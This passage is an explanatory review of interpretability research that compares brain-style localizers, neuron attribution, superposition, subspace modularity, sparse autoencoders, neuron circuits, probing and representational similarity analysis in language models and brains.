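Suppose neuron A has an activation of 3 on "keys" and 1 on "key", with a gradient of 0.5. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Neuron B has activations of 9 and 1 but a gradient of only 0.01, so its attribution is 0.08. If both neurons are equally variable, a localizer would rank B higher because its activation differs more between the two inputs, even though A has much more influence on the choice of verb.

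The method assumes that a neuron's effect grows linearly with its activation. If raising the activation from 1 to 2 changes the answer but raising it further does nothing, the gradient at 3 is zero and the estimate misses the effect. Han and colleagues therefore also ran ablations.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues used eight language tasks, twenty formal reasoning tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning tasks and nine social reasoning tasks. A physical task might ask whether an iron chain floats or sinks, and a social one how someone feels after losing a competition. Each task consists of hundreds or thousands of paired questions. The two questions in a pair have different correct answers but usually differ in only a word or a number. They kept only the pairs in which a model got both questions right.

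For each task, they added up the attributions over all the pairs and selected the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The models had 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. The neurons selected for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average (intersection over union), compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

Neurons selected using one task were ablated while the model was tested on another. Each neuron's activation was replaced with the value it has when the model is given the alternative version of the test question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

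| Domain | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy drop within the domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Neurons from other domains are a much better comparison than random units, because they also matter to the model. Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation, which the original language localizer study couldn't demonstrate.

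The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker. In the ablations, the difference between social tasks and other tasks was not statistically significant. This doesn't show in the overall average, because two thirds of the same-domain task pairs are from formal reasoning, where the effect is largest. If all four domains counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

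The replacement values also make the effects larger, because a value from the alternative question pushes the model towards the wrong answer as well as removing information. Han and colleagues repeated the ablations in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to zero instead. The drop within social reasoning was then only 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 in other domains. For language it was 8.5 points, compared with 0.7.

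"Modular" is also a strong word for these overlaps. An intersection over union of 12.9% means two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons, so most differ even within a domain. Two tasks from different domains share about 6%, which is dozens of times more than expected by chance. When the researchers selected the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The domains are therefore separated, but mostly in the neurons with the strongest effects.

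### Could something simpler explain the groups?

To check whether the method would group these tasks by domain in any model, Han and colleagues applied it to the smallest version of GPT-2, an old model that can do the language tasks but not the others. GPT-2 got both questions in a pair right 77% of the time for language, but only 3% to 9% of the time for the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. The grouping in GPT-2 was weak, and most of it disappeared when they left out the language tasks.

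This makes it unlikely that the method always produces four groups. But GPT-2 isn't an ideal control. It has so few MLP neurons that the top 0.1% is only about 37 per task, and overlaps between such small sets are unreliable. It also differs from the large models in much more than its ability to reason. A copy of one of the large models saved early in training would be a better comparison.

The groups could also reflect vocabulary, since social tasks mention people and feelings while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues used four methods to measure how similar the tasks' questions were in wording or meaning, and sorted the tasks into four groups by each measure. They scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of the four similarity measures, which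 compares whole sentences, scored 0.39.

Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their questions would predict. This effect was much smaller with the sentence measure (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47), so the meaning of the questions probably explains a good part of the grouping, but not all of it.

These controls compare only the questions. Han and colleagues calculated the attributions at the last token before the answer, when the model is about to produce a number, an emotion or a word such as "floats". All nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so the neurons they share might help the model write numbers rather than calculate. The overlap between arithmetic and code is some evidence against this, because several code tasks have words as answers. A stronger test would use physical and social questions that can all be answered "yes"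 or "no".

Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same question format, with two solved examples followed by a new case. This shared format may also explain some of the overlap between them.

### Do different kinds of grammar share units?

The choice of tasks can also make a domain look more unified than it is. Five of the eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' study test agreement, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different forms of agreement share unusually many units.

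The study's 67 points of grammar belong to twelve categories that linguists had defined on theoretical grounds. The researchers took the top 1% of units for each point and measured what percentage of them two points shared, where chance would give 1%. The average overlap was 69% for agreement between nouns and words like "this" and "these", 40% for agreement between subjects and verbs, and 23% for agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

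Most other categories overlapped much less. Grammar points about quantifiers, such as "every" and "at least", shared only 2.1% of their units with each other, slightly less than the 3.0% they shared with other categories. So the language group in Han and colleagues' study may largely reflect grammatical agreement, and a broader choice of grammar might have produced a much weaker group.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested Russian and Chinese in one model, Gemma-3-4B. In Russian, different types of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units, while agreement and other grammar shared 16% to 19%. The paper reports that the pattern holds in Chinese, but different types of agreement there shared only 0.5% to 2.5%, which is close to chance. Agreement in Chinese involves quite different rules, such as choosing the right counting word for a noun, so it may not form a single category for the model.

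Units for agreement overlapped by about 10% between English and Russian and by about 2% between English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar tended to share more of the units for matching verbs to subjects. In a larger set of 90 languages, Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72%, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, shared none. Closely related languages also have many similar words and endings, which may partly explain why they share more units.

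### Why the studies disagree

Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the conflicting results, although AlKhamissi and colleagues tested only small models and Han and colleagues only large ones. Four of the six models in Han and colleagues' study, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, were also among the eleven language models that Jamaa and colleagues tested. One method separated the domains in these models, and the other didn't separate them on average. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no clear effect of size.

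How researchers select units is a more likely cause, but so far studies that differ in selection method have also differed in the kind of unit. The three localizer studies selected entries of the residual stream by their activations, while Han and colleagues selected MLP neurons by their estimated effect. Zeroing an entry of the residual stream may damage many abilities however well it is chosen, because each entry combines the output of many blocks.

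Researchers could separate the two explanations by ranking both kinds of unit with both methods, using the four shared models and the same pairs of questions. If MLP neurons with high t-values separated the domains as well as those with high attributions did, the kind of unit would be the better explanation. If entries of the residual stream separated the domains only when selected by attribution, the selection method would matter more.

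Studies also use the t-value differently. Tsvilodub and colleagues selected the units with the largest t-values, positive or negative, so their Theory of Mind units could include some that respond more to the control stories. Jamaa and colleagues would have placed such units in their control group.

The number of stimuli also matters. With ten stories per condition, random variation alone would give about 1% of units a t-value above 2.55, and a unit needs a d-prime of about 1.1 to reach that level. With the language localizer's 240 items per condition, a d-prime of about 0.2 would be enough to reach the same t-value. A localizer with ten stories per condition can therefore miss many weakly selective units and pick up noise instead. Researchers could test this by running attribution patching on only ten pairs per task.

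But more stimuli alone wouldn't fix the arithmetic localizer, which already used 100 hard sums and 100 easy ones. Comparing hard sums with easy ones may not suit a language model. A person has to concentrate harder on 187 − 149 than on 7 − 4, and the brain scan detects the extra activity, but a transformer performs the same number of operations for each token, however hard the sum is. The units that respond more to hard sums may be responding to larger numbers. Han and colleagues used pairs such as "132 − 129" and "130 − 129", which avoid this problem because both sums are about equally hard.

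The scoring method could also hide a real difference. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, while Jamaa and colleagues labelled the options with letters and prompted the model to produce the right letter. An ablation might leave the model able to assign the right answer the highest probability but unable to match it to a letter. This would lower the scores on every test, whichever units the researchers removed. Scoring the same damaged models both ways would show how much this matters.

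### Do the groups match the brain's networks?

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain. Neuroscientists have suggested that the brain has specialised regions partly to save energy, since fewer neurons then need to be active for any one task. Han and colleagues argue that training a language model involves no such saving, so if models are modular too, the reason may be that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other.

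The researchers chose the four domains from neuroscience and assigned the tasks to them. They also told the algorithm that sorted the tasks by shared neurons to make four groups. The good match shows that these tasks form groups much like the expected ones, but it doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups. Most of the tasks are also clear examples of a single domain. A harder test would be a question that needs both physical and social reasoning, such as where a child will look for a ball that rolled downhill while the child was away.

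Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks in a brain scanner, so their assignments are partly predictions about the brain. Brain evidence does exist for computer code, and it supports the comparison with models. The answer isn't obvious in this case because code looks like a language, but programmers rely mainly on the Multiple Demand network to read it, and in the models it shared neurons with arithmetic.

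The match is poor in other ways. The Multiple Demand network responds to difficulty in general, so a true counterpart should also matter for hard physical and social questions. But removing the formal reasoning neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by only 3 points. They look more like neurons for mathematics, logic and code than a general system for difficult problems.

The language neurons differ from the brain's language network too. Someone with severe aphasia may be unable to understand a written question about an iron chain in a swimming pool. Without these neurons, the models lost less than half a point on such questions and on the other reasoning tasks, all but a few of which contain some English. The neurons that Han and colleagues call language neurons may therefore be used mainly to choose the right form of a word, while other neurons process the meaning of the question. The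 two studies thus removed different units under the same name, which also explains why AlKhamissi and colleagues reported that models without their language units failed every task presented in words.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues that models correspond to the brain's language network to some degree, because researchers can use a model's activations to predict the brain network's responses to new sentences. It doesn't claim a one-to-one match.

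The broader lesson also depends on models and brains having developed the same organisation independently. Han and colleagues compare this with bats and birds, which evolved wings separately. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and people tend to write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different places and in different words, so some of the separation could come from how human writing is organised. To partly control for this, researchers could train a model on documents that each mix several kinds of problem, and see whether separate groups of neurons still appear.

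## Is the single neuron the right part to examine?

Most of the experiments so far looked for abilities in single units or sets of units. But a network can keep two abilities separate while mixing both into every unit, and then no choice of units will reveal the separation. If removing a set of units damages both abilities, researchers usually conclude that the network doesn't separate them, and in this case they would be wrong. Neuroscientists ran into this problem in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and short-term memory.

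### Mixed selectivity in the brain

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Single cells responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task, a property called mixed selectivity. After the researchers removed the single cells' selectivity for one aspect from the data, they could still decode that aspect from the whole population.

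A cell that isn't selective for objects can still help identify them. Suppose a cell fires 10 times a second when object A comes first or object B comes second, and twice a second when A comes second or B comes first. It averages 6 times a second for each object, so it has no selectivity for objects. But if another cell signals the position in the sequence, the two cells together identify the object.

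The invented cell responds to a combination of object and position, so its firing rate isn't a weighted sum of the two. Such nonlinear mixing makes some tasks easier for the cells that receive the signals. Suppose a receiving cell should fire when exactly one of two signals, $a$ and $b$, is 1 and the other is 0. It can't do this by comparing a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ with a single threshold. Adding a cell that carries $a + b$ doesn't help, but adding one that carries the product $ab$ does, because $a + b - 2ab$ equals 1 when exactly one signal is 1 and 0 otherwise.

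*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes Rigotti and colleagues' result in terms of dimensionality, the number of coordinates needed to specify the population's activity. Nonlinear mixtures give higher dimensionality than pure selectivity or linear mixtures. The number of ways a simple readout can divide the conditions into two groups grows exponentially with dimensionality.

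How much the brain relies on mixed selectivity is less clear. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes both specialised and mixed cells in the prefrontal cortex. Some responded only to a number or only to a decision, and others responded to combinations.

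### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some of CLIP's units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, and language models seem to have many such units. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the neurons (1.7%) had explanations that captured more than half of the variation in their activation.

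In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one possible cause. A network may need to represent more features than it has units, where a feature is some property of the input, such as "this text is in French". It can do this through superposition, which means giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap slightly.

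For example, two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three features at angles of 120 degrees:

$$v_1 = (0,\ 1), \qquad v_2 = (-0.87,\ -0.5), \qquad v_3 = (0.87,\ -0.5)$$

To read feature 1, the next layer measures how far the activations extend along $v_1$. The result is 1 when only feature 1 is present and −0.5 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present. A nonlinearity that sets negative results to zero removes this interference. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each reads as 0.5, which is weaker but still detectable. If all three are present, the vectors cancel, leaving the same activations as when no features are present. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

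Both units in this example are polysemantic, but polysemantic units don't prove that a network uses superposition. The Alignment Forum post gives three other causes of polysemanticity. One is that the features have perpendicular directions, so they aren't in superposition, but the directions don't line up with the units.

### Why some coordinates are special

Whether features line up with units depends partly on the network's design. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own directions different from all others. Suppose two neurons have total inputs of 1 and −1, which the nonlinearity turns into 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first would give 1.41 and 0. The nonlinearity would leave these unchanged, and rotating them back would give 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Researchers call the neurons' directions a privileged basis because the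 design encourages features to align with them.

The residual stream has no such step, because each block takes weighted sums of the stream as input and adds its output back. If a researcher rotated the stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would produce exactly the same text. In Llama models, the rescaling step divides the stream by its size, which a rotation doesn't change, and the researcher can fold that step's learned multipliers into the next weights.

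Rotation is a problem for localizers that select entries of the residual stream. A copy of Llama-3-8B with its residual stream rotated and its weights adjusted to match would behave identically, but AlKhamissi and colleagues' procedure would find a different "language network" in it, and zeroing those units could do a different amount of damage. In practice the entries aren't interchangeable, since a few outliers matter far more than the rest. The architecture doesn't favour particular entries, but training seems to, perhaps because common training algorithms adjust each weight separately.

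### A separation that single units hide

Suppose a network carries two independent signals, $a$ and $b$, in two units:

$$u_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both units respond to both signals. Later layers can still recover each signal exactly:

$$a = \frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{u_1-u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If a researcher sets $u_2$ to zero, both formulas give $(a+b)/2$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the later layers get 0.5 for both signals. Ablating $u_1$ also damages both, so a researcher who lesioned one neuron at a time would find no dissociation. But the recovery formulas are a 45-degree rotation (with one axis flipped). If the researcher rotates the activations, sets the first new coordinate to zero and rotates back, this removes $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Setting the second new coordinate to zero instead removes $b$ and leaves $a$ unchanged.

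Sometimes a rotation can't separate two signals. Suppose $u_1 = a + 0.71b$ and $u_2 = 0.71b$. The directions of the two signals are 45 degrees apart, and a rotation can't change that angle. A linear map that also stretches and slants the space can separate them, since $u_1 - u_2 = a$ and $u_2/0.71 = b$.

### Searching for separate subspaces

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines three levels of modularity based on these cases. A network has unit-level modularity if two abilities depend on different units, orthogonal modularity if a rotation separates them, and linear modularity if a more general reversible linear map does. Each level includes the one before it, because reordering units is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of a linear map.

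The study used recurrent networks with 256 units. Each network was trained on 11 simple tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with animals. In one task, Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, DM1, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

To separate two tasks, the researchers multiply the network's 256 activations by a table of weights and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks, one for each task and one for everything else. They train the table together with two simple readouts so that each task's block contains enough information to produce the right answers. They then run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, convert the result back into ordinary activations, and measure accuracy on both tasks.

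Their double-dissociation index takes the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtracts the larger of the two unintended ones, counting negative results as zero:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\text{intended drops}) - \max(\text{unintended drops}),\ 0\big)$$

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, ten networks took moving coloured dots as input and had to report either the direction of motion or the colour, depending on a cue. They were right about 87% of the time. Removing the motion block lowered motion accuracy by 36.4 points and colour accuracy by 3.6. Removing the colour block lowered colour accuracy by 31.4 points and motion accuracy by 2.6. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so even a perfect separation would give an index of only about 0.37.

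For the Anti and DM1 tasks, how specialised the units were depended on the nonlinearity. With softplus, a smooth version of the function that turns negative totals into zero, 74% of units varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. With tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes every total into the range from −1 to 1, only 30% did.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
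|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal (rotation) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level scores come from ranking the units by how much they vary in each task. Learning the assignment of units to tasks instead raised the tanh score only to 0.08. A lesion study would therefore find no modules for these two tasks in the tanh networks, but a rotation reveals a clear double dissociation. In the motion-and-colour networks, which also used tanh, rotations failed and only more general linear maps worked.

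Tanh also acts on each unit separately, which gives the network a privileged basis, but this doesn't guarantee specialised units. One likely reason is that tanh is almost a straight line near zero (it turns 0.3 into 0.29), so a rotation changes very little when the units' total inputs are small.

### Could the search be too flexible?

A linear map for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable weights. A search with that much freedom might create a separation that the network itself doesn't have. The procedure also helps flexible maps somewhat. Every 100 rounds, the researchers estimate how selective the damage would be and keep the version with the best estimate. The linear search starts from an already trained rotation. The tanh score of 0.47 also matches the best result among the linear settings they tried.

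In the appendix, Saha and colleagues compared each learned map from the motion-and-colour networks with 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, and the random ones 0.0009. Random maps are a weak control because they weren't trained to separate anything. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, but that training gave them no real signals to separate.

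Tasks that share their computations are a better test, because the search then has two real tasks to work with. One pair was DM1 and a version of it with a delay between the stimuli. In the other, the network had to make the same comparison while ignoring a second set of stimuli. Even with the best linear settings, the index never exceeded 0.052, which is good evidence that the search doesn't separate every pair of tasks. The separation it does find is incomplete. In the motion-and-colour networks, removing the block for everything else lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the tasks also depend on information outside their own blocks.

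The evidence from vision and language models is weaker because Saha and colleagues didn't remove anything from them. They trained maps to separate a sentence's meaning from its grammar, and an image's content from its style, using photographs redrawn in the manner of various paintings. They tested the maps by retrieval. For each test image, they found the 99 nearest images within the style block and counted how many shared the test image's style. For the vision model Swin-Base, searching the style block returned 16 times as many style matches as searching the content block with a linear map, 7 times as many with a rotation, and about the same number with a map that only reordered units. With shuffled labels, all three ratios were close to 1. In the ResNet family of vision models, even linear maps barely separated style from content.

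Retrieval shows that information about style is easier to read from one block than from the other, but it doesn't show that the model uses the two blocks for different things. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, a single direction in the activations predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

Another weakness of the language test is that a grammar block might partly detect repeated words. The paper's example sentences with the same grammar, such as "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing", also share words like "through", "their" and "when". Saha and colleagues report little overlap between words at matching positions and propose adding behavioural tests. Some of the linear maps for vision models also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others, so tiny differences in the original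 activations could determine which images count as neighbours.

### Learning new units

A search for subspaces needs someone to specify the two functions in advance. Sparse autoencoders try to find useful directions without this, by learning a large set of new units to replace the original ones. In simplified form, an autoencoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list of features $f$, then uses the features to rebuild the activations:

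$$f = \max(0,\ W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most features at zero on any given input. If superposition has packed many sparse features into few units, this should help separate them. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) cites two milestones, a study by Bricken and others that split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features and one by Templeton and others that found about 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A related tool, the transcoder, uses a similar list of sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input.

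The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a consensus that researchers must move beyond the neuron as the unit of analysis. But the features that autoencoders learn also have problems. An autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, and the part it misses may be important to the model's computation. Features can also split, so a larger autoencoder may replace one "dog" feature with separate ones for puppies, terriers and dog food. And one feature can absorb part of another, as when a feature for words beginning with S doesn't activate on "snake" because a snake feature already covers it.

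Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, complain that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into tiny pieces. Their transcoders represented addition as a lookup table, with separate features for facts such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, although other research suggests that models use a more general geometric method. Common summary scores also often fail to distinguish autoencoders trained on real networks from those trained on random ones. Autoencoders nevertheless remain in use, and a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

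### The case for neurons

Researchers had often justified learned features by comparing them with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these comparisons used the wrong units. Earlier studies compared features with the MLP's output, the numbers it adds to the residual stream. These come after the last weighted sum, so they have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the MLP neurons instead.

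They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chose the right verb after phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars". They estimated each neuron's effect from 300 pairs of singular and plural phrases, kept the neurons with the largest effects as the circuit, and set all the others to their averages. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

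Here $m$ is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, and "none" means that every neuron is set to its average value. If the whole model scores 5, the circuit alone 4.8 and the fully ablated version 0, faithfulness is 0.96. Completeness is the same formula applied to the model with only the circuit removed, and it should be close to zero.

With a standard attribution method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. A better attribution method, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for the given input when calculating gradients, eliminated this difference. With this method, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

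Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 neurons with large effects, they picked by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Because the 23 neurons were hand-picked, the groups are weak evidence about the other 234, but the effects on the answers are direct evidence that the neurons they changed matter.

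The localizer studies and Han and colleagues' study of 46 tasks disagreed, but they differed in both the kind of unit they examined and how they selected units. Arora and colleagues kept the selection method the same and found that the kind of unit matters a great deal, which may help explain the disagreement.

### Groups of neurons that work together

To find a verb-agreement circuit, researchers first choose the task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five MLP neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting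 network into "communities".

They then tested the communities on ten million new prompts, using KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token have changed (0 means no change). A community explains the contribution of a set of layers if three conditions hold:

- Zeroing the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
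- Zeroing the other MLP neurons in those layers changes it little (at most 0.2).
- Zeroing the community and the other neurons together also changes it substantially, so the layers matter in the first place.

In the last two tests, the researchers left in place 17 "always on" neurons that were important on more than a fifth of prompts.

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing these neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

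Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect, even though one of them, in layer 14, can perform most of the group's function alone. Another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, is less redundant, and removing a single neuron from it raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

For 10.3% of the new prompts, a community explained the contribution of at least one layer, and for 3.3%, a community explained the contribution of at least twelve. This search is also flexible enough that it could find matches by chance, because a prompt counts if any one of thousands of communities passes on any subset of its layers. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Most of the effect is therefore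 real, but chance accounts for a noticeable part of it.

In one version of the smaller run, the researchers selected the most active neurons without estimating their effect on the output. Coverage fell to 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. The selection method therefore matters even when the kind of unit stays the same, which may help explain why localizers that rank units by activation perform poorly.

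Most of the communities have simple functions. Of those that the researchers classified using a language model, 42% handle common phrases such as "each other", and less than 4% handle retrieval or computation. About nine in ten prompts remain unexplained. Some may involve computations spread over many neurons, but the method could also have missed small groups, especially since it examined only the last token of each prompt.

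### How neurons can be both mixed and useful

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons directly with the features learned by 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In late layers of several models, these "neuron features" accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

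They also found that a neuron can look monosemantic or polysemantic depending on which activations a researcher examines. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. In an automated test of whether a feature responds to one recognisable kind of text, neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it included weaker ones. The CLIP unit that responded strongly to African national symbols and more weakly to ethnicity fits this pattern.

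This explains much of the apparent conflict. A circuit for verb agreement can consist of a few strongly active neurons even if each also responds weakly to other things. A small circuit therefore doesn't prove modularity. Arora and colleagues showed that about 200 neurons are enough for agreement, but not that removing them would spare unrelated abilities.

Neuron features were also more reproducible than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, the two shared 9,800, of which 7,600 were neuron features. When each had a million, they shared only 22,000. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a transcoder has much the same form as the MLP it is trained to imitate, and copying a neuron is an easy way to reduce its errors.

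Learned features still capture some things that neurons miss. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself for 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, whereas the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer became active, and transcoder features combining two to four neurons isolated the meaning "red". Neuron features are also rare in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses the features that don't match neurons, because those features contributed little to matching how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

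Nobody has yet shown by ablation whether a language model contains separate subspaces that can't be seen in its individual neurons. Researchers could test this by applying Saha and colleagues' three levels to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B for two abilities, such as verb agreement and addition, and removing each resulting block in turn. If a learned assignment of neurons separated the abilities as well as a rotation did, neurons would be adequate units for separating them. If only rotations or linear maps worked, and the same search failed to separate two abilities known to share their computations, the case for examining subspaces instead would be strong.

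## What can be read from the pattern across many units?

In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, two tasks shared the same units but depended on different patterns of activation. Brain-imaging researchers have studied such patterns since about 2001. They test whether the pattern across many voxels differs between conditions, whereas a localizer finds the most responsive voxels. *Decoding the Brain* contrasts activation-based analysis, which averages the signal over a region, with information-based analysis, which keeps each voxel's signal separate.

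Suppose a region has two voxels. Faces produce signals of 3 and 1, and bodies produce signals of 1 and 3. The regional average is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish faces from bodies. But the first signal minus the second is 2 for faces and −2 for bodies. Real voxels are noisy, and each one's signal may differ only slightly between conditions, but combining many voxels can distinguish the conditions reliably.

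Kim, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Discriminable spatial patterns of activation for faces and bodies*, found that faces and bodies activated largely overlapping areas of the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain. They found no separate region for either when they compared signal strength directly, but the pattern across voxels still distinguished the two in places where signal strength did not.

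### Decoding from voxels and from activations

The best-known early study of this kind is by James Haxby and colleagues, who scanned people looking at faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled pictures. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* describes a reanalysis of their data. Each person saw all eight categories once in each of 12 scanner runs, which gives 96 patterns per person. The researchers trained a classifier to name the category from the patterns in 11 runs, tested it on the remaining run, and repeated this until every run had been the test run.

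Haxby and colleagues found information about a category even in areas that responded most to other categories, according to *The PyMVPA BIDS-App*. A researcher who kept only the most face-selective voxels would therefore have missed some of the information about faces.

This procedure is called multi-voxel pattern analysis. Researchers who study artificial networks use the same procedure under the name of probing. They record activations for inputs with known labels, train a simple classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear version as

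$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, or of voxel signals in a brain study. For each label, $A$ has a row of weights and $b$ has a constant. Each row gives a weighted sum, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1. For the two-voxel region, the weights could be (1, −1) for "face" and (−1, 1) for "body". A face would then score 2 for "face" and −2 for "body", which softmax turns into probabilities of 98% and 2%.

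The idea came from neuroscience, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky point out in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They cite brain studies from 2003 onwards and the first probes of artificial networks from 2016.

### Comparing a brain with a network

A probe needs labels, and its weights apply only to the system it was trained on. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems directly by checking whether stimuli that produce similar patterns in one also produce similar patterns in the other.

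Suppose researchers show a person pictures of a cat, a dog and a car, record three voxels, and then give the same pictures to a network and record four units:

| Picture | Voxels | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Dog | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| Car | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

They first calculate how different each pair of patterns is within the same system. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, which runs from 0 for patterns with the same shape to 2 for opposite ones. The cat and dog patterns have a correlation of 0.5 in the voxels, so their dissimilarity is 0.5. The full list of values for a system is its dissimilarity matrix:

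| Pair | Brain region | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cat and car | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dog and car | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Finally, they correlate the two columns. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* uses Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders. Both columns here put the pairs in the same order, so their correlation is 1. With three pairs, two random orders would match one time in six, so real studies need more stimuli. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used 118 pictures, which gives 6,903 pairs. It built one matrix for each brain region and one for each layer of an image-recognition network.

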